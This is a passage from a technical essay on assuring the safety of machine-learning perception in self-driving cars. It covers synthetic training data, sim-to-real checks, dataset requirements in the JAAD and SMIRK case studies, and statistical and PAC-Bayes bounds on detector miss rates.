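Engineers can stage dangerous events on a closed track. For example, a motorised platform can pull a soft, child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van while the car's own cameras record it. The lens effects and motion blur are real, but the dummy doesn't move quite like a child and the track has few backgrounds. A network could learn to recognise the dummy or the track, so developers should vary both.

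### Simulated and generated examples

Simulation can supply dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Engineers build a street in a graphics engine, place a child behind a van and render the view from the car. The software records the child's exact position, so nobody has to draw a bounding box, and changing the child's speed or the position of the sun takes little effort. SMIRK, the emergency braking system of Borg and colleagues, relies entirely on simulated images. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* that images from such simulators often lack realism and that building enough variety takes a lot of engineering work.

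Image editing changes only part of a real photograph, as with the synthetic rain and fog in Hawkins's traffic-sign example. Konushin, Faizov and Shakhuro (2021), in *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks*, inserted signs of classes absent from the training set into real street photographs. They used neural networks to choose plausible positions and to match each sign's appearance to its surroundings. Mixing these images with real ones improved both their detector and their classifier.

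A generative world model learns from a large collection of videos to produce new ones. The system that Ren and colleagues built at NVIDIA works in four steps:

1. Software turns the labels of a real recording into a simple video of lane lines, road edges and boxes around road users.
2. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for example from a clear evening to fog. The world model then generates a front-camera video that fits the layout and the new description.
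3. Another model generates matching views from the other cameras.
4. A vision-language model looks for faults such as vanishing objects. This step removed 3 per cent of the videos.

The road users stay inside their bounding boxes, so the original labels still apply. But unless engineers edit the layout, the same pedestrians walk the same paths in the foggy version as in the clear one. The method therefore adds new weather to a known situation much more easily than it adds a new situation.

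Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments. It produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can alter a scene by changing its description, its layout or the actions of the car. The company claims the model can simulate situations its fleet has never observed, and its examples include a tornado and an elephant. The announcement is weak evidence that these examples fill gaps in coverage, because it gives no figures for how closely the model's output matches real sensor data or how much it improves driving.

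### Gains on rare classes

The most useful experiments add examples of a rare class to the training data and then test the model on real recordings. Jiang and colleagues did this with mined examples from the Waymo Open Dataset. Humans labelled a tenth of the recordings and 1,268 mined vehicle tracks, about 3 per cent of the remaining tracks, and software labelled the rest. Average precision for large vehicles rose from 43.6 to 57.1, close to the 60.2 of a detector trained entirely on human labels. For ordinary vehicles, it stayed above 90.

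Selecting tracks for rarity worked better than selecting them for difficulty when both were tested in a simpler version without the best labelling software. Selecting by rarity gave an average precision (AP) of 48.3 for large vehicles. Selecting the tracks with the worst detections gave 34.1, even though this method used the true labels to find them.

The table shows Ren and colleagues' results on real recordings after they added synthetic examples. The first two rows cover vehicles only, and the last covers a model that predicts the path the car should take.

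| Test | Synthetic data added | Rare or difficult cases | Wider result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector, 2,000 real clips | As many clips again | AP in fog: 26.5 → 30.8 | AP in all conditions: 29.9 → 33.7 |
| Camera detector, 20,000 real clips | As many clips again | AP in fog: 41.8 → 44.2 | AP in all conditions: 45.9 → 48.9 |
| Lidar detector, 1,000 real clips | Generated lidar scans | AP for buses: 15.5 → 18.1 | AP for cars: 37.1 → 36.6 |
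| Path prediction, 135,000 real clips | 2% of the number of real clips | Error around vulnerable road users: 0.774 → 0.692 | Error in all scenes: 0.920 → 0.923 |

The synthetic clips helped in fog, but ten times as many real clips helped far more. The gains in fog were also about the same as the gains across all conditions, so the synthetic clips may have served as general extra training rather than making up for missing fog data. The path prediction result is more encouraging for the coverage argument, because a small, targeted addition reduced the error around vulnerable road users by about 11 per cent and had almost no effect elsewhere. However, a closer match to recorded paths does not show that the car would avoid a collision.

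Simple image filters that imitate bad weather cost much less than video generated by a world model and can achieve part of the same gain. In a test of lane detection, the filters raised the F1 score in rain from 0.458 to 0.483, about half the improvement from the same amount of generated video, which raised it to 0.506.

All these figures come from the company that developed the method. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an independent check, although it promotes a rival method. Zeng, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies usually trained a detector on synthetic data and then on real data, which gave it twice as much training as the detector it was compared with. When they trained a detector on real nuScenes data alone for the same total number of passes, it reached a mean AP of 38.4. The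 five earlier methods had scored between 35.4 and 38.1, though one of those scores covered only vehicles.

The method of Zeng and colleagues inserts 3D models of objects into existing videos. Adding 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones raised the mean AP from 34.5 to 36.1 with normal training, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 with twice as much training. At a higher image resolution, the gain with doubled training was larger, from 42.2 to 43.6, and came mostly from buses, trucks and construction vehicles. Objects inserted close to the car helped less than distant ones, probably because they blocked the view of other objects. This is a concern for situations such as a child behind a parked van, where the child appears close to the car.

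Results for people are less consistent. *RareBoost3D* (2025) reports that synthetic lidar data improved results on persons, bicycles and motorcycles by 3 to 10 per cent over simple baselines, but two earlier augmentation methods did better on bicycles and motorcycles. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a study of rare animals, found the largest gains when the simulated images varied greatly. Rendering the same child in the same coat many times may therefore add little.

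### Dangerous scenes for end-to-end models

Seyam and colleagues examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model, in a simulated benchmark. In 95.9 per cent of them, the model had detected the other vehicle but still planned a path that led to a crash, so more pictures of vehicles in the training data would hardly have helped.

They therefore generated scenes that target the model's weaknesses. They built a fast stand-in for the model, which takes the positions of road users as input instead of images. An optimisation program then searched for ways another vehicle could move into the path of the car driven by the stand-in. For each of these attacks, a second program calculated a safe escape for the car, which became the example of correct driving. It rejected the 15 per cent of attacks that left no escape. A world model then rendered 50 scenes as video, and the researchers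 further trained the planning part of the original model on a mix of these scenes and normal driving.

The collision rate fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent for SparseDrive, another end-to-end model, which had its own set of 50 scenes. The benchmark uses a different rendering method from the training scenes, so the models did not just learn the quirks of one renderer. But the experiment tested them only in simulation, not in a real car.

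DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points when the researchers trained it on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 points when they trained it on the scenes for SparseDrive. This complicates the coverage argument for end-to-end models, because a set of dangerous scenes that is sufficient for one model may be insufficient for another.

### Does the network treat a simulated child like a real one?

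A safety argument that relies on synthetic data must also claim that the network treats a synthetic member of a class as it would treat a real one. A simulated child running into the road counts towards coverage only if this claim is true. The claim is supported when training on synthetic examples improves results on real examples of the same class, but the experiments above mostly concern vehicles and weather, so developers need more direct tests.

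One way to measure the gap between real and synthetic images is to compare matched pairs. Virtual KITTI 2, for example, recreates recordings from the KITTI dataset frame by frame, with the same camera path. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) matches individual objects in real and synthetic images and compares how well a detector performs on each. It demonstrates the method on rocks in images of lunar terrain. According to *C-DFF* (2026), poor alignment within pairs makes the gap look larger than it is. If exact pairs are too expensive, developers can compare groups of images with similar content, as *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) proposes.

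Matched pairs can also be used to check whether a detector fails on the same cases in real and synthetic data. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 real children and 20 of their 100 synthetic copies. The miss rates are identical, but the detector may be missing mostly different children in each set. If it misses both versions of the same 20 children, the simulation reproduces the detector's weakness. If it misses both versions of only four, the overlap is what would be expected by chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4), and the simulation does not help predict which real children the detector will miss.

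Feature distance does not require pairs. Seyam and colleagues note that researchers judge generated driving videos almost exclusively by measures of visual quality such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the feature vectors of real images (r) and synthetic ones (s):

FID = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

Here μ is the mean of the vectors, Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if both sets have the same mean and covariance. But the vectors usually come from a general image network rather than the detector under test. The distance also compares whole sets, so ten badly drawn children among 10,000 good street scenes would barely change it.

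Even if a network's outputs for a real image and a synthetic one agree, it may have reached them in different ways. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues tested this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), using three driving networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change in the pixels that would shift the output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of the parts of the image on which the output depends. If a steering prediction depends on the lane markings in the real image but on the sky in the synthetic one, the two maps will differ even if the angles match.

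A comparison of 96 real images with synthetic versions from ten generators gave 2,880 cases across three networks. In 426 cases, or 15 per cent, the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and matching output, but the evidence maps for the two images ranked among the most different. On 60 further pairs, agreement between outputs was almost uncorrelated with the distance between the maps.

The rule ranks cases against one another, so the 15 per cent does not estimate how often simulation misleads developers. The images also come from only a few scenes, and none of the networks detects pedestrians. Safaei and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. Their result still weakens any argument that treats realistic images and matching outputs as sufficient evidence.

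### When there are no real examples to compare

Checks based on matched pairs, feature distances and shared failures all require real examples, but developers generate scenes of children running into the road because they have so few real ones. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) describes the same problem. No dataset of real scenes matched the errors that the researchers were studying, so they tested occlusion, which is related, by hiding cars to different degrees in real and synthetic images and comparing the effect on the model. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces the effect of occlusion, but much weaker evidence about the other errors.

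The generator may also have the same gaps as the detector. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often have trouble producing rare events accurately because real training data contains so few of them. If a world model's training data includes almost no sprinting children, it may generate a child with an adult's gait. A detector trained on similar recordings might detect this figure easily and still miss a real child. Filtering the videos with another model does not solve the problem if that model's training data has the same gap.

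Developers can reduce the circularity by testing parts of the situation. They could compare the network's responses to simulated and real versions of children standing at the kerb, adults running on a closed track, and dummies emerging from behind a van. If it responds alike to both versions in all three tests, it is more likely to respond alike to simulated and real running children. But this is an inference from similar cases. It relies on the simulation generalising to an untested case, and the coverage argument was supposed to avoid relying on that kind of generalisation in the detector.

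A few real examples would provide a more direct check. Suppose developers obtain 30 independent, representative recordings of children running out, build a synthetic copy of each, and find that the network treats both versions alike in all 30 pairs. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of pairs it treats differently is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 per cent. At one event per million kilometres, collecting 30 examples would take Waymo's fleet a little over nine weeks and the fleet of 50 test cars six years. The developers could not also use these recordings for training, even though the detector might benefit from them.

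## What happened when datasets were checked against such requirements?

In 2020, Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public dataset against the data requirements for their crossing detector and judged that it satisfied only two of the 14. Two years later, Borg and colleagues adapted the same requirements for SMIRK, their emergency braking system, and concluded that its detector met every performance requirement. The results differ mainly because Borg and colleagues had narrowed the operational design domain so far that simulated data could cover it, rather than because they collected better data.

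### From one rule to 17 requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues start from the rule that the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and first work out what this requires of the detector. They assume a car travelling at 60 km/h that slows by about 20 km/h per second when braking on a damp road, and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop comfortably. Constant braking at that rate would take about 25 metres, which leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for the car to react. The detector is allowed to miss a person in one frame out of five because the next component in the system ignores changes that last a single frame. Gauerhof and colleagues also assume that anyone within a metre of the crossing intends to cross, which is cautious but may cause some unnecessary stops.

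These figures belong to the first requirement, RQ1. RQ2 requires the same performance in every situation within the ODD, and RQ3 requires it despite defined component failures. The other 14 requirements concern the data, and most of them follow from the first three. For example, the requirements for varied weather and varied pedestrians follow from RQ2, and the requirement for images that show the effects of failures, such as a scratched lens, follows from RQ3. An assessor can therefore trace a data requirement to the hazard it should help prevent.

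The dataset they checked is JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, 25 of which show designated crossings.

| Requirements | What the data must provide | What JAAD provides |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4–5 | Roads seen from a vehicle, with crossings of types found in the UK | No UK locations, and no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights) |
| RQ6 | Types of pedestrian who may use UK crossings | Children and a man pushing a buggy, but no people with disabilities, umbrellas or waterproof jackets, and no variety of skin colour |
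| RQ7–8 | Image format and camera position like the car's own | Satisfied |
| RQ9–10 | A sufficient range of environmental factors and pedestrians | Rain and snow, but no fog, sunset or variety of sun positions, and nobody running |
| RQ11 | A sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car |
| RQ12 | A sufficient range of occlusion | Some people partly hidden by gates or cars |
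| RQ13 | A sufficient range of examples of system failures | None |
| RQ14–16 | Accurate bounding boxes and labels | No information on how anyone checked them |
| RQ17 | Comparable numbers for each class and feature | No control over the numbers, and little information about them |

Even one of the two passes seems generous. Gauerhof and colleagues accept the image format because the resolution is compatible, but they mention elsewhere that the videos come from consumer cameras. Their stated reason for the requirement is that two lenses can distort an image differently.

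Some gaps would be easier to close than others. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest generating images for missing weather and masking parts of pedestrians to add occlusion. For British crossings, they think new recordings may be better. However, the check does not rank the gaps by their effect on safety. A detector might find people just as well on an unfamiliar type of crossing, whereas a shortage of distant pedestrians affects detection at the point where the car has to decide.

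### Miss rates by size, occlusion and snow

Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD, using SqueezeNet, a small neural network. They report a log-average miss rate of 29.03 per cent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. This measure combines the miss rates at several settings of the detector, from strict ones with few false detections to lenient ones with many. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for all images and the second is for images with snow.

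| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78 / 39.30 | 54.12 / 47.01 | 62.18 / 55.89 |
| 75–100 | 20.22 / 13.78 | 28.91 / 19.08 | 36.49 / 27.65 |
| 100–200 | 7.96 / 9.08 | 16.14 / 19.92 | 25.72 / 32.21 |
| 200–400 | 7.47 / 4.44 | 13.18 / 7.92 | 19.05 / 12.39 |
| 400–600 | 10.76 / no figure | 21.18 / 15.77 | 31.03 / 34.00 |

The detector did worst on the smallest figures, which are the closest in size to the people the car must detect at 50 metres. Even these figures may be too large. If the car's camera, which produces images 1,280 pixels wide, had a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees, an adult 1.75 metres tall would appear about 48 pixels tall at that distance, and the test would leave out most of the people on whom RQ1 depends. For small figures in full view, the detector's log-average miss rate was 46.78 per cent. This is not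 directly comparable with the limit of one frame in five, because it is not the share of frames missed at one fixed setting, but it suggests that the detector was far from meeting that limit.

The miss rate was lower with snow than without it in ten of the 14 cells that have figures for both. This is surprising if we expect a network to do badly on conditions that are scarce in its training data. One possible reason is that JAAD shows snow only on the ground, never falling, and a person in a dark coat may stand out better against white ground than against wet asphalt. The network can also learn a person's shape from images without snow and use it in images with snow, so it does not have to learn every combination separately.

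However, the snow results are weak evidence that the detector is safe in snow. JAAD covers only five locations, most videos come from one of them, and the snowy scenes may be easier for reasons unrelated to snow. Gauerhof and colleagues don't report how many pedestrians each cell contains or how they divided the images between training and testing. For pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, snow raised the miss rate at every level of occlusion. Falling snow could hide people and reduce contrast, but the data doesn't test this.

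A low count in a class is therefore a reason to test the detector on that class, but it does not predict the result.

These miss rates come from one small network in 2020, and a current detector would probably do much better. The gaps in JAAD, such as the lack of fog, would remain because a better detector does not change the videos.

### SMIRK and the six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues built their safety case with AMLAS, the method of Hawkins and colleagues. It has six stages:

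1. Define the scope of the safety case for the learned component.
2. Turn the safety requirements of the whole system into requirements for the component.
3. Write data requirements and produce three separate datasets, for development, internal testing and independent verification.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Have the model tested on verification data that had no influence on training.
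6. Integrate the model into the system and test it there.

Each stage ends with an argument, and the whole process produces 34 items of evidence, including documents, datasets and test results. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors. AMLAS specifies which claims developers need to support but leaves them to work out the details for their own system.

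SMIRK's ODD is a rural road with one lane, clear markings and green fields on either side. It is always daytime, with clear weather and the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Nobody sits or lies on the road.

The team took its pedestrian types from the simulator's object catalogue rather than from traffic observations or accident statistics. The available figures were three women and three men in casual to business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. This makes the class list complete for the simulation, where only programmed figures can appear, but not for a real road.

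### Replacing the word "sufficient"

Borg and colleagues adapted the data requirements of Gauerhof and colleagues, and deliberately replaced the word "sufficient" to make them more specific.

| Subject | Gauerhof and colleagues | Borg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sufficient range within the ODD | Complete range within the ODD |
| Pedestrians | Sufficient range within the ODD | All types in the ODD, and all angles of view of an upright person |
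| Speed | Not stated separately | From standing still to 15 km/h |
| Distance | Sufficient range, up to what the car needs for its decision | All distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Occlusion | Sufficient range of levels | Different levels |
| System failures | Sufficient range of examples | A range of examples |
| Balance | Comparable representation of each class and feature | Fairness with respect to gender and age, and both positive and negative examples |

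Distance and speed now have numerical limits, which anyone can compare with the data. The new wording for occlusion and system failures is no easier to check than the old.

The team then generated the data with scripts. Each of the eight figures crosses the road from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances, which makes 560 scenarios per figure. In another 56, the figure walks or runs along the road, towards the car or away from it. With 616 scenarios for each figure, there are 4,928 scenarios with people. A further 100 show basic shapes such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. The images and labels take up about 185 gigabytes.

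The four speeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. None of the figures stands still, although the required range starts at standing still. This gap may not matter much in a single image, since a person in mid-step looks similar at any speed. But it would have been impossible to notice if the requirement had still been a "sufficient range" of speeds.

The training data alone has a larger gap, because it contains no children. To keep the three datasets independent, the team gave each of them different figures. The development data, from which the detector learned, contains two men and one woman, and the boy and the construction worker appear only in the verification data. Borg and colleagues compare the proportions of the whole dataset, which covers all eight types, with those of fatal accidents in Sweden. Children make up 12.5 per cent of the figures and 12 per cent of the people killed.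 But the detector was trained only on adults, so SMIRK's case for detecting children depends entirely on generalisation.

### Results for the worker and the boy

On the verification data, the detector missed very few pedestrians within 80 metres but produced false detections in 0.21 per cent of images, more than the permitted 0.1 per cent. SMIRK therefore has a safety cage, which uses an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct an image of the detected object. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK rejects the detection. This should keep the car from braking hard for a traffic cone and possibly causing a crash.

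The cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The table shows how the misses at all distances divide between the groups. Each group in the verification data contains only one pedestrian figure, so Borg and colleagues' "males" are all the same construction worker, and their "females" are all the same woman in business clothes.

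| Group | Misses without the cage | Misses with the cage | Share missed with the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 | 87 | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 6.4% |
| Anyone touching the edge of the image | 165 | 226 | 21.9% |

Nearly all of SMIRK's failures to detect the boy occurred when he was more than 80 metres away, where he fills only a few pixels and the requirements don't apply. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed him in 0.6 per cent of images. Real detectors on real streets missed far more children in the tests by Li, Chen and colleagues. All 69,301 images in SMIRK's group show the same boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, on an empty road in perfect weather, so their large number makes the estimate more precise only for him.

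The construction worker is the more worrying case. The detector found him almost every time, but the safety cage then rejected him in about 2,500 images, presumably because he looked unlike the three people in the training data. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres of the car. If he appears at that range about as often as the boy, who followed the same routes, SMIRK missed him there in roughly 9 per cent of images.

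The requirement allows a rate of up to 7 per cent within 50 metres. SMIRK passes because the limit applies to all pedestrians combined, and their rate is 3.2 per cent. It would probably have failed if the limit had applied to each type of pedestrian separately. The published log of erroneous behaviour covers occlusion, distant children and the cage's poor performance at close range, but not the worker.

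Another requirement was counted as met only because the results table used a looser limit than the original wording. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive frames, SMIRK must miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame, so it may fail in at most 1 per cent of sequences. With the cage, it failed in 2.3 per cent, which the table compares with a limit of 3 per cent.

Tests of the complete system were more reassuring. Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK began to brake in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit her. SMIRK never braked for the basic shapes.

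Several claims remained unresolved. Borg and colleagues found no settled way to specify negative examples, meaning objects that the detector should ignore. A simulator includes only the ones in its scripts, whereas real streets also contain unplanned ones such as bins, statues and shop-window dummies. The occlusion test covers only people who are entering or leaving the picture, because the ODD has no objects, such as parked vans, that could hide a pedestrian. All the pedestrians have the same simulated radar signature, which may have affected the results. The team did not systematically analyse how the safety case would transfer to a real car, but they expect data management to be among the stages that would change most. They state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

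### What public driving datasets document

JAAD is only one dataset, and other public datasets may be better documented. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a review by Abbaspour and colleagues, examines several of them. It first appeared in 2025 and was later revised. All its authors work for Qualcomm, a chip company that also supplies the car industry, so this is an industry assessment, not an independent one.

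The review uses nine data properties from ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. For each property, Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence in the publication describing the dataset. They rated the evidence as explicit if it matched the property's definition, and as partial if it was not fully specified, measured or open to audit. Explicit evidence of completeness could be, for example, a stated coverage target or a check that the descriptive information about each recording is complete. For representativeness, they looked for an analysis of how the dataset's distribution differs from the intended ODD.

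Four datasets of real recordings received "partial" ratings for both completeness and representativeness: KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X, which combines data from sensors on cars and at intersections. The evidence was explicit for properties such as traceability, which lets others reconstruct how someone used the data. Two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, also received "partial" for completeness and representativeness, because their coverage depends on the scenarios users create.

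A rating of "partial" describes a dataset's documentation, not the data itself. The Waymo Open Dataset might contain every class on a developer's list, but the developer could not confirm this from the dataset's publication. The creators are not necessarily at fault, because they built these datasets largely to compare research models, and nobody can set a coverage target without knowing the ODD of a particular car. A developer who reuses such a dataset has to define the target and count what the dataset contains.

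Independence, the separation of training data from test data, had even weaker support. KITTI was rated "partial", and Abbaspour and colleagues found no evidence of independence for the other three datasets. They cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 in which the same places often appeared in both the training and the test data. Models that draw maps while driving scored significantly lower once the researchers used separate locations for training and testing. A developer could therefore mistake a model's familiarity with a street for good performance on a class of situations or objects.

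### Who decided what was enough?

Gauerhof and colleagues use the phrase "sufficient range" in all five of their completeness requirements but never quantify it. They could still reject JAAD because it has no examples of some conditions, such as fog. JAAD does have some examples of occlusion, and they propose adding more but cannot say whether the existing ones are enough. Their conclusion that JAAD fails is sound, but the same requirements would be much harder to apply to a dataset with a few examples of every condition.

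Borg and colleagues gave numerical endpoints for some ranges but did not say how many examples must lie between them. The team chose seven walking angles and ten distances, and offered no calculation to show that three angles would have been too few. They took their performance limits from elsewhere. The 93 per cent accuracy requirement is an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team tested in the simulator whether it was suitable. Representatives of the partner organisations reviewed the requirements in formal inspections, and a separate company led the verification. The first three authors then met online and concluded that the remaining system tests had passed. This procedure is reasonable for a research project. The safety case was also peer reviewed when the team submitted the paper, but only people within the project judged the test results.

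Abbaspour and colleagues give a worked example that requires at least 10,000 annotated images. They say that reviewers should verify that 10,000 is statistically adequate for the ODD, but the example contains no such calculation. Their tests correctly reject a dataset of 11,000 images if only 9,500 have annotations. Another requirement sets a maximum occlusion of 70 per cent for pedestrians, and the tests accept a person 69.9 per cent hidden and reject one 70.1 per cent hidden. This limit would exclude the people more than 75 per cent hidden, on whom the crossing detector did worst at every size. Hawkins's traffic-sign example is stricter about combinations because it requires every viable one, but it sets no minimum number of images for each.

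Gauerhof and colleagues make the most useful proposal for defining "sufficient" in a remark about groups of pedestrians. JAAD includes groups of up to 11 people, and they suggest comparing the detector's performance on groups with its performance on individuals. If it does worse on groups, the developers should add more images of them. The number of examples would then depend on measured performance instead of a guess made in advance. To stop developers from declaring the data sufficient whenever it suits them, they could be required to state the acceptable miss rate for each class in the assurance case before training begins, and an independent team could hold the test images. A 7 per cent limit for each type of pedestrian would probably have required the SMIRK team to add construction workers to the training data.

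## What would an argument from generalisation have to show?

If developers set a maximum miss rate for each class before training, they can judge from test results whether the training data was sufficient. Developers who argue from generalisation make a stronger claim, that the trained model meets its requirement on all inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions, including kinds of input that were missing from training. They make no claim about what the training data contained.

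### The claim in symbols

In their 2019 paper, Burton and colleagues treat the requirement as a contract. The model must give certain guarantees whenever its input satisfies certain assumptions. Let I be the set of possible inputs and M(i) the model's output for input i. A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions, and G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantees. The strictest version of the claim is then

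for all i in I with A(i): G(i, M(i))

For the crossing detector, the assumptions might be a British road in daylight and a working camera, and one guarantee might be a position within 50 centimetres of the true one. A single counterexample refutes this version, and testers can deliberately search for one. They would almost certainly succeed with any real detector, so Burton and colleagues weaken the claim to a probability, ρ:

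ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance, for inputs with A(i)

ContractPerformance is a threshold such as 99.9 per cent. Nobody can try every input, so developers take a measurement E on a sample s and infer the rest. The paper calls this the evidence contribution:

E(s) > MeasurementTarget ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance

In the simplest case, E is the share of tests that the model passes. Developers can read the left-hand side off a test report, but they need an argument for the arrow. Burton and colleagues list four claims that would support it:

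- The sample can reveal the faults that would violate the requirement.
- The sample is representative of the inputs.
- The measurement correlates with the model's actual performance.
- The result extends to the whole input domain, even where nobody knows what causes the failures.

The 2019 formulas leave out how often each input occurs. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds this. If P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in the ODD, the condition becomes

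Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i) and G(i, M(i)) / Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion. The left-hand side is an average over everything the car meets, and rare classes barely affect it. An argument about classes therefore has to apply the formula to each class separately.

### How many cases without a miss?

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all n test cases. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

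p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent, developers need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

They need more to be 95 per cent confident about many classes at once. With 100 classes, a simple method is to divide the accepted 5 per cent chance of error equally among them, so that each class gets 0.05 per cent. The 3 then becomes 7.6, the natural logarithm of 2,000.

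| Permitted miss rate | Cases for one class | Cases per class for 100 classes jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 76,006 |

At 0.1 per cent, the developers need about 760,000 cases in total, and even that is enough only if the detector never misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.01 per cent, ten times better than required, would still have a 53 per cent chance of at least one miss in 7,600 cases, so it would fail the test in about half of the classes. Developers can allow for misses, but then they need more cases, because a single miss raises the bound for one class from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

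This calculation can support a claim about the overall miss rate without a list of classes, which is an advantage over the coverage argument. A random sample of encounters includes pedestrians from unlisted classes about as often as the car will meet them. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 belongs to some unlisted class, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. In that case, the detector could fail on the class every time without affecting the result.

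### Dependent cases and reused tests

Consecutive video frames are not independent cases. If a detector finds a woman in a red coat in one frame, it will very likely find her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, because almost nothing has changed. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of frames per pedestrian and r is the correlation between results for the same pedestrian. Suppose 3,000 frames show 30 people, with 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.9. The effective sample size is 3,000 / 90.1, or about 33. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then about 9 per cent, compared with the 0.1 per cent that the number of frames suggests. A test without misses also gives the developers no way to estimate r, so the cautious choice is to count each pedestrian once.

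They then need to define failure for an encounter, for example as missing the person in more than one frame in five. Encounters with different pedestrians may still not be independent if they all happened at the same crossing on the same afternoon.

Repeated testing also weakens the bound. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases. If developers try 20 such versions, each on a fresh test set, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same test set can be worse. Suppose the developers look at the five images that a version got wrong, adjust the detector until it gets them right and run the test again. The new version may have no misses even if its miss rate on the road has hardly changed. The formula no longer applies, because the developers chose this version partly for its results on those images.

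An independent team can prevent this by keeping the test images to itself. If the team reports only whether each version passed, stops at the first pass and allows at most 20 attempts, about 6,000 cases are enough for the 0.1 per cent limit. This is only twice the original number, but the developers learn nothing about what went wrong, so they need a separate set of images for finding and fixing weaknesses.

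### Bounds from learning theory

Mathematicians have tried to derive limits on a network's error, called generalisation bounds, from the training data and the training process. Many of the best-known bounds belong to a family called PAC-Bayes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" means that the bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

The method starts with a probability distribution over possible networks, called the prior (Q₀), which must not depend on the data used for the bound. Training produces another distribution, called the posterior (Q). A quantity called the KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, review several versions of the bound, including this simple one:

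L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(K/2), with K = (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

L is the true error, L̂ is the error on n training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 50,000 images, a training error of 2 per cent, a δ of 5 per cent and a divergence of 5,000, the bound is about 24 per cent. If the divergence is 100,000, the bound exceeds 100 per cent. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no classifier can be wrong more than 100 per cent of the time.

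Vacuous bounds were long a problem for large networks because each of their many weights can add to the divergence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed the network to give the first non-vacuous guarantee for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gave such guarantees for ordinary trained networks. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports that classical bounds became vacuous at about 100,000 parameters in tests on handwritten digits, and proposes a bound that does not grow with the number of parameters.

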